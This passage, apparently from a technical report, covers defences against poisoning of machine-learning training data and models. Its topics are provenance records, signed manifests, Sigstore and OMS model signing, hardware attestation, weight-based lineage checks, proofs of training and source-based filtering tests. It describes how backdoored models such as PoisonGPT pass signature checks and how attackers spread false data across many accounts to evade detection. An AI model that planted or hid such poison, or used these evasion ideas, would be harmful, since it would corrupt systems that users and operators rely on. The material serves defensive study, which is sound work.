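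When a model writes training examples for another model, the entry for their source often contains little more than "synthetic", which leaves out most of their history. An investigator would have found nothing odd in the number lists from Clarke and colleagues' German experiment, but knowing which model wrote them, and under what instructions, would have given the investigator a lead.

The G7 working group includes the methods for creating synthetic data among the facts to record. For an investigation, the record should include the generating model and its version, the prompt, the settings, any examples the model was given, and the filter that selected its output. The company can then treat the generating model as a parent in the lineage graph. If the company rents that model over the internet, it usually can't compute a hash of the weights, so it should record the provider's version name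 and the date, and mark the hash as unknown.

Merging also obscures a model's ancestry. Developers can combine two models with the same structure by averaging their weights, without any training data. A weight of 0.6 in the merged model could come from 0.2 and 1.0, 0.5 and 0.7, or any other pair with the same average, so the merged file alone doesn't reveal its parents. Those parents may also be merged models. The person who does the merging therefore has to record each parent's hash, the method and the proportions, and keep the parent files. An investigator can then repeat the merge and test each parent separately.

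### Keeping records long enough

Companies often delete logs on a fixed schedule to save money or limit their exposure if somebody steals them, but poisoning can go unnoticed until after the logs are gone. An attacker might file false reports in January, and the company might train a model on them in March, release it in June and not notice the problem until December. If the company deletes report logs after 90 days, it will have lost the names of the attacker's accounts before it releases the model.

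The AI Act's minimum retention period for logs is too short for this case. The European Commission's *Article 12* page describes automatic logging of events over a high-risk system's lifetime, and providers must keep those logs for at least six months, according to the text of Article 19 reproduced by activeMind.legal. The appliedAI Institute notes the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. When the investigation took place in December, six months of logs would have gone back only to June, well after the false reports. The logs also cover only the system in operation, so a company could keep all of them and still have no record of who supplied its training data.

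A better rule is for the company to keep the source records for as long as any model that learned from the data, directly or through a parent model, remains in service, and for some months afterwards. The NSA accepts that companies may need to delete old data even from a database that otherwise only accepts additions. In that case, the company can delete the content and keep a short entry with the identifier, the date and the reason, so that an investigator doesn't mistake a routine deletion for tampering.

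Longer retention conflicts with privacy when the records identify users. An investigator needs to know that the same account filed 750 reports but seldom needs the owner's name, so the company can replace each account name with a code. An ordinary hash is a poor choice because anyone with a list of email addresses could hash them all and look for matches. A keyed hash mixes in a secret number. The same account still gets the same code every time, but someone without the secret can't test guesses. The company should store the secret apart from the records and let only a few people use it.

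These codes reduce the risk but don't remove it, because anyone with the secret could link them back to people. For that reason, they still count as personal data under European law, and a user may have the right to have them deleted. Changing the secret every month would give more privacy, but each account would then get a new code every month, making it much harder to spot a spammer who filed a few reports at a time over a year. One compromise is to keep the secret for as long as the source records, and to store general facts, such as the month when an account was opened, instead of names and exact addresses. This makes it harder for the company to connect two accounts that belong to one person, which matters most against attackers who use many accounts.

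## Verifying a dataset or model before it is used

A source record describes the file a company meant to use. Someone may have changed the file since it was recorded, or the downloaded copy may never have matched the record. The company can check for both problems before each training run and again before loading a finished model.

### Building a signed manifest

The producer of a dataset first hashes every file. If a file is very large, the producer splits it into chunks of fixed length and hashes each chunk. A 1 TB dataset in 1 GB chunks has 1,000 hashes, which take up about 32 kB. A process that hashes 1 GB per second needs about 17 minutes for the whole dataset, and sixteen such processes in parallel need about one minute. If someone alters the data, the chunk hashes also show which chunks changed.

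The producer then lists the files and their hashes in a manifest. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends one manifest for all of a model's files, including weights, configuration and tokenizer. If each file had its own signature, an attacker could combine an old tokenizer with new weights and every signature would still be valid.

Below is a manifest for the spam filter's snapshot 7, next to the hashes the training program computes from the files on disk. The hashes are invented and shortened.

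```
file                   in manifest    on disk
reports/week-12.csv    9f2c...41d0    9f2c...41d0    same
reports/week-13.csv    03be...c7a8    e61d...5f02    DIFFERENT
supplier/march.csv     7a15...09be    7a15...09be    same
labels.csv             c4d8...e233    c4d8...e233    same
root hash              58f1...b6a4    d290...1c7e    DIFFERENT
```

Somebody has changed the file for week 13, perhaps by only one character. The root hash, a single value that identifies the whole snapshot, has changed too, because the program computes it from the other hashes in the list. The training program should now stop. To find out what changed, staff need a saved copy of the original file.

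The program should also stop if it finds a file that the manifest doesn't list. If an attacker adds a malicious script next to a model's weights, all the listed files still match their hashes.

An attacker who can edit the manifest can replace its hashes, so the producer signs the manifest. The attacker could still sign the edited manifest with another key, producing a valid signature from the wrong person. The company therefore has to know in advance whose signature to expect.

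### Logging the signature and checking it

Producers have traditionally signed files with a private key that they keep for years, so a thief who copies the key can sign malicious files until somebody notices. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids long-lived keys. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the training program proves its identity through a login service and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then stores the signature and certificate in a public transparency log.

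The log provides evidence that the producer signed while the certificate was valid, so users can still verify the model years later. It also lets a company see everything signed in its name. If a rogue employee signs an altered model, the log will contain an entry that the company doesn't recognise, but this helps only if somebody monitors the log.

The verifying software also has to confirm that the log entry is for the file being checked. Debian's *CVE-2026-22703* describes a flaw in older versions of Cosign, a tool for signing software, that could make it accept an unrelated entry. An attacker with a stolen identity could have used such an entry to pass the check without logging the malicious file.

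The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication. Users should verify the model after downloading it and again just before loading it into memory, because anyone with write access to the disk where it is stored could alter it in between.

The user first compares the signer's identity with a list of trusted signers, then checks the signature, then recomputes the hashes. A company can add its own rules at this point, such as a ban on pickle files. In the spam filter's pipeline, run 13 would check snapshot 7 and pretrained model B before training, and the mail servers would check model 13 before loading it.

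| Check | What a pass shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes match the manifest | These are the files on the list | Someone may have replaced the list as well |
| Signature is valid and from the expected identity | That identity signed this list | Someone may have poisoned the files before signing, or stolen the identity |
| Log contains the signature | The signing is on public record | Nobody may have looked at the record |
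| Protected hardware attests to a training run | A known program processed known inputs | The inputs may be poisoned, or someone may have extracted the hardware's key |

None of these checks shows that the training data was clean. The false "not spam" reports in snapshot 7 would pass them all, since the spammer filed them before the company computed any hashes.

### Signed manifests for datasets

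*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) describes VAMP, an adaptation of an earlier Microsoft system for authenticating images and video. In VAMP, each dataset, piece of training software and model has a signed manifest. Whoever trains a model first verifies the manifests of its inputs, then signs a manifest for the model.

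The new manifest contains pointers to the inputs' manifests. For the spam filter, a user could start from model 13 and follow the pointers to snapshot 7 and pretrained model B, verifying a signature at each step. The pointers therefore form a signed version of the lineage graph.

VAMP can also check data during training. Training programs usually read examples in small groups called minibatches, and VAMP can store a hash for each minibatch. If somebody alters the dataset partway through a long run, the program can detect the change when it reaches the altered minibatch. But developers often try several minibatch sizes, and each size needs its own set of hashes. For 2 million examples in minibatches of 64, that means 31,250 hashes, or about 1 MB, so the main inconvenience is computing them in advance.

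VAMP can record the manifests in a distributed ledger, which works much like a transparency log. Stokes and colleagues point out that the ledger preserves the order of publication. An attacker who sets a computer's clock back before signing a file still cannot insert the signature earlier in the ledger.

The system assumes that all of its computing infrastructure is secure, including every computer's operating system, which is a large assumption. Stokes and colleagues consider it reasonable because VAMP's designers made security their main concern. It is less reasonable for the machines that train models, because many engineers need to use them. If an insider changed the weights before the company computed their hashes, as ByteDance's intern could perhaps have done, VAMP would protect the altered model.

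The paper's title also overstates what VAMP can do. VAMP can expose changes made to a dataset after its publisher has signed it, which would include split-view poisoning if the publisher hashed the original images. It cannot recognise poison that was in the dataset before signing. Stokes and colleagues claim in their conclusion only to mitigate one class of data poisoning.

### Signatures on published models

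In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of a library for signing models, which it developed with Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues describe its format in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. An OMS signature is a separate file, so it works with any model format. It contains a list of hashes of the model's files and one signature over the whole list. Producers can sign through Sigstore or with their own keys and certificates.

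The format can hold other facts about a model, but Maruseac and colleagues describe training data sources as something to add later. A basic OMS signature therefore identifies the signer and the files but not how the files were made.

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. To verify a model, a user downloads it with its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then runs the OpenSSF tool. NVIDIA also recommends checking the tool's hash, since users install it from PyPI, where the attackers published their altered versions of LiteLLM.

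NVIDIA signs each model just before publishing it, so the signature would not reveal tampering between training and signing. One of NVIDIA's example catalogue pages is for Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature on that model shows that NVIDIA published this copy, but a user who wanted to know whether it matches Meta's own release would have to compare it with files from Meta.

It is less clear how far Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, has adopted the format. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that the foundation integrated OMS into Kaggle, but the details it gives are of an experiment with a prototype, in which the site signed each model automatically during upload using the identity of the uploader's account.

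OpenSSF suggests that if models were signed, users would no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or from a spoofed account. They would still need to know the name of Meta's real account. The "EleuterAI" account that hosted PoisonGPT could have validly signed the model in its own name, and a person could overlook the missing "h" in the signature as easily as in the web address. A program that compared the signer with a stored list of trusted names would detect the mismatch.

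The signing software is still fairly young. Google called version 1.0 the first stable release, but Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) labels that later version, released in October 2025 and still the latest in May 2026, "Alpha". The release before it added signing methods and hash algorithms but also introduced a bug that caused an error with the default signing settings, according to Sigstore's *Releases*. A bug like that stops people signing but doesn't weaken existing signatures. A company that requires verification before deployment should still test new versions first, because a fault in the tool could block every deployment.

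According to Google, signing a model during training and verifying it before every use lets users trust it only if the training infrastructure is trustworthy. VAMP relies on a similar assumption, which a company that rents its computers may have little basis for making.

### Attesting to the training run

Researchers at Intel Labs tried to rely less on that assumption. Their system, *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), runs each step of the pipeline in a trusted execution environment. This is a protected area of a processor that isolates a program's memory from the rest of the machine and its operator. The processor can also measure the software running there and sign the result.

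Before a run, Atlas compares the hash of each input with a known good value in a transparency log. During the run, it records changes to the data, weights and settings. Afterwards, it hashes the output and uses a key generated inside the protected area to sign an attestation covering the inputs, the software and the result.

Each attestation also contains the hashes of the attestations for its inputs. If somebody later rewrites the attestation for snapshot 7 to hide a file that went into the snapshot, the attestation's hash will no longer match the one recorded in the attestation for run 13, which reveals the change. To avoid detection, the attacker would also have to replace every later attestation and the entries in the log.

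The log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, in which a program hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one value remains. In a log of a million entries, a user needs only about 20 other hashes to confirm that a given entry is included.

A verifier can then check more than a signature. It first checks the signatures and hashes, then whether the hardware measurements match the expected system, and finally the model's history, as far back as the company's policy requires. The measurements would differ if the operator of a rented machine had swapped the training program for another, but none of these checks would detect data that a supplier had poisoned before the company first hashed it.

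Atlas added less than 8% to training time in all tests, mostly to generate manifests. Storing the results of earlier checks and running checks in parallel cut verification time by up to half. These are preliminary figures from two fine-tuning jobs, one on the language model BERT and one on a model that ranks search results. They don't measure the overhead of training a large model across thousands of processors.

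Atlas also had only weak support for attestation on GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in training large models. Hardware support has since improved. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a system from the company OPAQUE that releases the key to encrypted weights only after the receiving machine proves what it is running. OPAQUE says it has run this check on an NVIDIA H100 GPU, though its public tests skip the GPU part.

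Better software can't protect hardware attestation from an attacker who has physically extracted the signing key from a chip, because signatures made with the stolen key are as valid as real ones. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on such chips, and Spoczynski and colleagues leave these attacks out of scope.

### Whether signing only moves the trust

In Business Today, Pal, Rai and Nag argue that attestation only shifts trust from the artifact to whoever vouches for it. With ordinary software, an auditor can often rebuild a program from its source code and compare hashes. Identical training runs usually produce different weights, so a different hash after retraining doesn't show that a model was tampered with. Nobody can read the weights to see what they do, either. A backdoored model can therefore have valid attestations. Pal, Rai and Nag give the example of a system that reads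 lung scans in 200 hospitals, where an attacker inside the release process could replace the model at every site and still produce valid signatures.

An attack in September 2026 supports their point. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* describes how somebody used a maintainer's account to publish malware in a package on npm, the main index for JavaScript software. The project's usual release process built the package and attested to it, so the malicious version had valid provenance. CloudSEK, the security company that investigated, said, "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest." The malicious version was the latest one available for about 36 minutes.

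An attacker may also take over a trusted identity without stealing anything. npm lets a maintainer name a GitHub repository that may publish a package. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) explains that npm used to store only the repository's name. If the maintainer later renamed or deleted the repository, someone else could register the old name and publish new versions of the package with valid attestations.

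This is the same weakness as model namespace reuse on Hugging Face. GitHub gives every repository a permanent number, and npm could have caught the switch by checking that number. GitHub, which owns npm, says it has shipped fixes. Nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw. A company that keeps a list of trusted signers should store each signer's permanent identifier where one exists.

*Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) argues that signatures add something to hashes. A hash in a lock file shows that a package hasn't changed since somebody recorded it, but not that it was the right package. Signatures and attestations help establish that by linking the package to a publisher and a build process. They do so only partly, because the expected publisher's build process can still produce the wrong package, as the September attack shows.

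Signing reduces the number of people and systems a user has to trust, which is the better reply to the objection. Suppose 40 people can replace the spam filter's model somewhere between training and use, including registry administrators, storage engineers and staff at a model hub. Three of them can also change the program that trains and signs it. Without signatures, an attacker can replace the model using any of the 40 accounts. If the mail servers reject unsigned models, the other 37 accounts are no longer enough. Their owners could still delete the model, but not replace it unnoticed.

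The Coalition for Secure AI similarly argues that a model hub cannot alter a model undetected if users check the producer's signature. It also argues that, to stay hidden, attackers must compromise several parties, such as the system that builds a model and the one that signs it. With the npm package, however, one stolen account was enough because the release process signed whatever was in the repository. The benefit of signing therefore depends on how well a company guards the signing step, for instance by requiring a second person to approve any change to it. The npm attacker rewrote the release process 14 minutes before it could publish unattended, and CloudSEK recommends an alert for such changes.

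Anyone who verifies a signature must still trust the signing software. On December 3, 2026, Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* disclosed a flaw in Sigstore that let an attacker who had stolen one login token forge valid signatures indefinitely, even though certificates should have expired after about ten minutes. Sigstore accepted a mathematically degenerate public key, under which one fixed signature is valid for every message. It also accepted timestamps that made a new signature appear to date from the certificate's ten minutes. The maintainers fixed the flaw on November 22, the day Chainguard reported it. The fixes included Sigstore's Python code, which the OpenSSF tool builds on, so anyone verifying models should make sure they have the update.

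The objection is correct about poisoned data and dishonest or compromised signers, but it is much weaker for tampering after signing, which includes many of the ways an attacker could replace a finished model. Even the critics in Business Today recommend signed lineage records and hardware attestation for training the most critical components.

### Comparing weights to establish ancestry

Many models have no signature or reliable history. Hugging Face hosts more than 2 million models, and a publisher can modify someone else's model and claim to have trained it from scratch. In April 2026 Cisco released the Model Provenance Kit, a free tool that assesses whether two models have a common origin. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* explains how it works.

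The kit relies on traces that the original training run leaves in a model's weights. Fine-tuning changes many weights only slightly, so the new model still resembles its parent. The weights of independently trained models are almost uncorrelated, even if the models have identical designs. The kit measures this correlation on a sample of layers. It also compares the token embeddings, the normalization layers, and how the size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last. It combines five such measures into a score between 0 and 1. In Cisco's test, the threshold for calling two models related was 0.70.

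The score leaves out the tokenizers because unrelated models often use the same one. However, the kit first compares the models' configurations, and if their architecture specifications are identical, it classifies the pair as related without examining the weights. This saves time, but anyone can train a new model with a copied configuration, so a user who needs to be sure should look for a match in the weights.

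Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs. It classified 96.4% of them correctly, missing three related pairs and wrongly matching one unrelated pair. Its precision (the share of reported matches that were real) was 98.1%, and its recall (the share of real matches that it found) was 94.6%. The kit recognised every ordinary fine-tuned model and every model stored at lower numerical precision. It made mistakes after drastic changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with 4 layers.

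The kit can also compare a model with a database of about 150 base models. At a rate of one false match in 56, a model unrelated to any of them would produce two or three false matches. The real rate is probably lower, because Cisco included unrelated pairs that it expected to be confusing, but a single error is too little data to estimate it. A match from a database search is therefore a reason to investigate further.

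The kit runs on an ordinary processor and settles the easiest cases in milliseconds, but it needs the weights of both models being compared, so a customer who can reach a model only over the internet can't use it. It also can't be expected to detect ancestry that comes through data, because a new model trained on another model's answers can learn that model's faults without sharing any of its weights.

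Common ancestry doesn't make a model safe. PoisonGPT should score as a close relative of GPT-J-6B, because Huynh and Hardouin changed so little of it. An investigator could still use the match to identify which original to download for comparison.

### Proofs of training

Comparing weights cannot show what data a developer used to train a model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, consider a developer who has to prove this to an auditor. The developer hands over the training data, the code and the checkpoints saved during training. Repeating the run would take the auditor as much computation as it took the developer, and the weights would still not match exactly. Choi and colleagues therefore look for less compute-intensive signs that the developer's account is true.

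One sign is that a model predicts an example slightly better just after training on it. The researchers measure this as follows, where loss is higher when the model predicts worse:

```
memorization = average loss on examples kept out of training
               - loss on this example
```

A training example's memorization is the average loss on examples kept out of training minus the loss on that example. If those losses are 3.2 and 3.0, its memorization is 0.2. In the experiments, average memorization of each portion of the data peaked at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on it, then slowly declined. If a developer invents a checkpoint or skips some of the declared data, the peak is missing or too small.

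A dishonest developer might also construct a false dataset after training that seems to produce the finished weights. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues have the developer compute a hash of the whole dataset before training and use it to set the random starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one character of the data would give a completely different order, which would not fit the peaks in the checkpoints. The method can't help with a model already trained without it.

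As a final check, the auditor can retrain the model from one checkpoint to the next and measure how much the result differs from the developer's checkpoint. Small differences are normal, so the auditor sets a tolerance by repeating untampered runs.

Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens with 18 checkpoints. The memorization and data-order tests used 1% of the examples and about 1.3% as much computing as the original training. Retraining three of the 18 segments would add about another 17%. The tests detected checkpoints spliced from two runs, and others that the researchers had made by averaging real ones.

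These checks are much weaker against training data that the developer doesn't report, because an auditor can't measure memorization of unknown examples. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% of code from GitHub to one segment, the weights moved further than usual, and retraining confirmed that something was wrong. But that addition was about 25 million tokens, while the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' study contained about 420,000, roughly a sixtieth as many. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect backdoors inserted with so little data or with small edits to the weights.

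An auditor who retrains segments at random may also miss the altered ones. If the developer altered only one of 18 segments, an auditor who retrains three has a 17% chance of including it. If the developer altered half of them, the chance of including at least one rises to about 90%.

*Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) describes Proof-of-Training-Steps, a method for checking training while it is happening. After a training step, the trainer reports the new weights and the batch of data used. The auditor repeats the step from the same earlier weights with the same batch, but updates only the last layer or last few layers. For a single step, those layers end up the same as if the whole model had been updated. Over several steps, errors grow because the auditor leaves the other layers unchanged, so the method works best one step at a time.

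The researchers tested it by fine-tuning four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. In three of them, the last layer alone revealed the mismatch when the trainer had secretly poisoned 10% of a batch. In the fourth, Llama-3.2-1B, the last layer revealed it only when 50% of the batch was poisoned, though repeating a few more layers revealed smaller amounts. They did not test batches with less than 10% poison, and an insider could try to stay below that level by adding one bad example at a time.

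Checking a step was up to three times faster than training it, so checking every step would add at least a third to the compute needed. An auditor who checked one random step in 20 would add under 2%, but would have only a 5% chance of catching a single poisoned step. The insider would have to poison about 45 steps before the auditor had a 90% chance of catching at least one. The auditor also needs the data, the settings and hardware identical to the trainer's. The method is a poor fit for LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning with less compute, because LoRA doesn't update the layers that the auditor repeats.

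Both methods compare a model with what its developer declares. If the spam filter's developers unknowingly declare a poisoned supplier file, the auditor trains on the same file, the results match, and the poisoning goes undetected. Proofs of training are therefore mainly useful against a dishonest contractor or employee. They could also reassure a customer buying from an unfamiliar developer, if the developer is willing to show an auditor all of its data, code and weights.

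## Using source records to find suspect data

The false "not spam" reports in snapshot 7 pass every hash and signature check, so the company needs another way to find them. A single false report looks much like an honest user's mistake. But an attacker usually controls only some of the accounts, devices or suppliers that feed a pipeline, so the bad examples tend to share a source. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017) used this pattern in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* to design a test that judges all the examples from one source together. As far as they knew, it was the first defence to use provenance to filter out poisoned data before training.

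### Removing one source at a time

The basic method needs a trusted set, meaning examples that staff have verified or that come from a source the company controls. The defender chooses a provenance feature, such as the account that filed a report or the sensor that took a reading, and divides the untrusted data into segments that share its value. The test then runs as follows:

```
for each segment:
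    train model A on all the remaining untrusted data
    train model B on the same data without this segment
    measure the accuracy of both on the trusted set
    if B is more accurate, flag the segment and leave it out
```

Nelson and colleagues' spam-filter defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), makes this comparison one message at a time, using filters trained on only 20 messages. Adding a message from a word-list attack made such a filter misjudge, on average, at least 6.8 more legitimate messages in a test set of 50 messages, compared with at most 4.4 for ordinary spam. The gap is clear, but those attack messages contained tens of thousands of words. A false report on one short advertisement would have a much smaller effect, and the company would be more likely to notice it by testing all of an account's reports at once.

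Testing by segment also takes less training. RONI trains at least once per example, whereas the segment test trains once per segment, plus once at the start. Removing a segment requires no extra training run, because model B becomes the next model A. For 1,000 readings from ten sensors, the segment test needs 11 training runs, while RONI needs at least 1,000.

Suppose the spam filter's 200,000 reports came from 10,000 accounts, and one training run takes a minute. Testing every account would take about a week on one machine, and testing every report would take about 139 days. If the company grouped the accounts into 100 segments by the week they were opened, testing every segment would take less than two hours.

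Developers are unlikely to pretrain a large language model even ten times for this purpose. Retraining a smaller stand-in model would take less compute, but *ToxScreen* showed that poisoned data can affect small and large models differently. The method is more practical for fine-tuning data and small classifiers.

Removing one account out of 10,000 may also have no measurable effect. *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments* (2018), a follow-up by Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, suggests picking 10 to 20 segments at random and training on them with and without the suspect segment. The defender repeats this several times with new random segments and averages the results. Each run is small, and many can be done in parallel.

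### When no data is trusted

Some companies can't afford to verify any of their data. For them, Baracaldo and colleagues describe a second version of the test:

1. Divide the data into segments, and randomly put half of each segment in a training set and half in an evaluation set.
2. For each segment, train one model on the whole training set and another without that segment.
3. Compare the two models on the evaluation set, after taking out that segment's examples there too.
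4. If the model trained without the segment does better, remove the segment from both sets for good.

A small simulation in the 2017 paper shows that the third step is essential. Each example is a number, x, with a label of 0 or 1. In the 200 legitimate examples, x is centred on zero and a label of 1 becomes more likely as x rises, so the best boundary between the labels is at x = 0. A compromised source adds 10 examples at x = 10 and 20 at x = 1, all labelled 0.

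A logistic regression, a simple classifier, puts the boundary at 2.84 when it trains on everything. Without the compromised source it puts the boundary at -0.20, which is almost right. But the measured accuracy depends on what is in the evaluation set:

| Evaluation set | Accuracy when trained with the source | Accuracy when trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Includes the source's examples | 82% | 78% |
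| Leaves them out | 82% | 93% |

About ten of the false examples at x = 1 end up in the evaluation set. Their false label is 0, so the evaluation counts the skewed model's answer of 0 as correct and the repaired model's answer of 1 as an error. The examples add up to 230 (the paper gives 240), so about 115 are in the evaluation set, and ten extra errors lower the repaired model's measured accuracy by nearly 9 percentage points. That is more than the repaired model gains on the other examples. A defender who left the source's data in the evaluation set would conclude that the source was improving the model.

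Only a source record makes it possible to identify the false examples and remove them. After the random split, nothing else connects the false examples in the evaluation set to those in the training set. Their values aren't enough to identify them, because about 27% of genuine examples at x = 1 would also have the label 0.

### What the experiments found

Both papers simulated devices that each contributed the same number of examples, all poisoned if the device was compromised and all honest otherwise. In the main experiments, the attacker took honest examples from a synthetic dataset with two classes, switched their labels and moved their values towards the other class. The researchers then trained a support vector machine classifier. They compared the segment test with an improved version of RONI and with a perfect filter that removed exactly the poisoned examples.

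These are some of the accuracies that Baracaldo and colleagues reported in 2017:

| Examples per device | Devices compromised | Perfect filter | No defence | Segment test | RONI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 90.5% | 50.1% | 75.4% | 50.6% |
| 10 | 70% | 76.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 10% | 93.1% | 85.8% | 83.4% | 89.0% |
| 50 | 20% | 93.0% | 62.1% | 72.8% | 65.9% |
| 50 | 50% | 92.5% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 50.0% |
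| 70 | 10% | 92.9% | 87.8% | 88.0% | 90.1% |

The segment test did best against heavy attacks. With 10 examples per device and a fifth of the devices compromised, it recovered well over half of the lost accuracy, while RONI recovered almost none. But the test could reduce accuracy when attacks were light. With 50 examples per device and a tenth of the devices compromised, the model was less accurate with the test than with no defence, and RONI did better.

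A likely reason is that this version of the test flags a segment for any improvement in accuracy, however small. If one of ten devices is bad, the test could wrongly remove any of the nine good ones, and each mistake discards a tenth of the data. Baracaldo and colleagues warn about the harm from such false alarms when segments are large.

The paper's results are inconsistent once half the devices are compromised. The researchers say neither defence improves accuracy at that point in an experiment with 100 examples per device, but their table for smaller segments shows the segment test raising accuracy from 50.0% to 83.3%. Segment size may explain the difference, though the paper doesn't discuss it. The test also did better with half the devices compromised than with a fifth, which is odd and suggests the averages are noisy. The 2018 paper repeated the experiment with an improved method and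 reported gains even with 70% of devices compromised. A company shouldn't count on the test working once half its sources are bad.

The test also needs a fairly large trusted set. With ten honest devices and two compromised ones, it needed at least 120 trusted examples to do better than no defence, and about 280 to come close to perfect filtering. In a second experiment, on handwritten 4s and 0s, 150 trusted examples gave nearly perfect results. But the training set had only 120 examples, 20 of them poisoned, so the model could have been trained on the trusted examples instead.

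Other defences that rely on verified clean data have the same problem. *SAGE* (2026) reports that they commonly assume between 100 and 10,000 verified examples. The accuracy of one defence fell from about 0.9 to 0.7 as the verified share of its training data shrank from 20% towards 0.5%. *SAGE* also points out that investigations and expert reviews produce both known good and known bad examples, but that existing defences use only one of the two.

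There is much less evidence for the version for wholly untrusted data. The only evidence in the 2017 paper is the simulation above. In 2018 Baracaldo and colleagues tested this version on the handwritten digits with 8%, 17%, 25% and 33% of devices compromised. It improved the model at 8% and 17%, but at 25% and 33% it did no better than using no defence, probably because too much of the evaluation set was also poisoned.

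### Honest sources that look suspicious

To reduce false alarms, the 2018 paper adds a calibration step. The defender repeatedly (20 times in the paper) takes a segment's worth of trusted data, trains the model with and without it, and records how much the accuracy changes. The defender then flags an untrusted segment only if removing it improves accuracy by more than the average change plus one standard deviation.

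If these changes follow a normal distribution, about 16% of honest segments will exceed that threshold. That means one or two false alarms for ten sensors, but about 1,600 for 10,000 accounts. A company with that many accounts would have to set the threshold higher and accept missing weaker attacks. It should also review a flagged account's reports before removing them.

Some of these false alarms would follow a pattern. If one supplier provides all of the spam filter's Welsh messages and the trusted set contains only English, removing that supplier might slightly improve the measured accuracy while making the filter much worse for people who write in Welsh. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) found a similar conflict in methods that train a model to do well on every group in its data. These methods have difficulty distinguishing legitimate examples from poison.

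Removing sources can also change a model's behaviour when there is no attack. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) took two datasets of human ratings and removed the annotators who gave inconsistent answers. For 18.6% of prompts, this reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. Before a company drops a large source, it should check which of the model's decisions would change.

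### Attackers with more than one source

The segment test assumes that sources act independently. In the 2018 paper, Baracaldo and colleagues show how two compromised devices can defeat the version of the test for wholly untrusted data. They again start with 200 honest examples and a true boundary at 0. Device A adds 40 examples at x = 5 and device B adds 40 at x = 2.5, all falsely labelled 0. Together, these 80 examples move the learned boundary to 4.54.

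When the defender tests device A, it removes A's examples from the evaluation set but keeps B's. The model trained with A scores 89%. Without A, the boundary moves back towards 0, the model's answers on B's false examples count as errors, and the score falls to 78%. Because the score is lower without A, the defender concludes that A is harmless. B can also make an honest device look harmful by placing its examples slightly differently.

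In this simulation the defender can still catch B, because its examples look like ordinary poison. The paper therefore recommends testing all the other devices again each time the test flags one, including those flagged earlier. This increases the number of tests from k to as many as k², where k is the number of segments. That would be up to 2,500 tests for 50 suppliers and up to 100 million for 10,000 accounts. Testing the most suspicious segments first should reduce the number.

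Repeating the tests doesn't help if no single source matters enough for the test to flag it. Take the earlier spam filter, which stopped blocking a message when 900 false "not spam" reports cut the spam share of similar examples from 90% to just under half. Suppose the reports came from forty accounts, with 22 or 23 each:

| Accounts removed | Share labelled spam | Filter's decision |
|---|---|---|
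| None | 47.4% | Deliver |
| Any one of the forty | 47.9% | Deliver |
| Any five | About 50.3% | Block |
| All forty | 90% | Block |

Removing any one account changes no decisions, so the test finds nothing wrong with any of the forty, however often the company repeats it. If the attacker opened all forty in the same week and the company groups accounts by the week they were opened, a single test exposes them. Payment details or login addresses might also connect them. Which provenance feature the company chooses can therefore matter more than the details of the test, and it can only group by features it recorded.

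An attacker who knows this can open accounts at different times and use different addresses. Limits on what each account can contribute don't stop someone with enough accounts, and the segment test and federated learning have the same weakness. *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) notes that attacks succeed more often as the attacker controls more participants, and that creating fake participants requires far fewer resources than controlling real ones. The countermeasures in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) include stronger identity checks and a limit on how many new participants can join in each round. The limit slows an attacker but doesn't affect fake participants who joined long ago.

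The source labels also have to be genuine. In the 2018 paper's main example, a regulator places air-quality sensors around factories, and each sensor signs its readings with a secret built into its hardware. A factory manager can still release a chemical next to a sensor on a day with clean air, to hide the link between the chemical and pollution. This makes the readings misleading, but the manager can't make them appear to come from another factory, so the regulator can still test the sensors around the manager's factory as a group. If the manager could forge the labels, the regulator might remove an honest factory's data instead.

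A stolen account is harder to deal with because its label is genuine but it sends a mix of honest and false data. In the experiments, compromised devices sent only poisoned data, but a stolen email account might hold 200 honest reports from its owner and 20 false ones from a spammer. The honest reports could hide the harm done by the false ones. Grouping the data by two features, such as account and month, would separate most of the honest reports from the false ones but create many more segments to test.

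### Harm that overall accuracy misses

Accuracy on a trusted set is a poor test for a backdoor, because the trusted examples don't contain the trigger. RONI failed for a similar reason against attacks aimed at one future email. Removing the poisoned segment that planted a backdoor may even lower accuracy, because it also removes some honest examples. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, note that trigger attacks can succeed almost 98% of the time after altering as little as 0.1% of a dataset.

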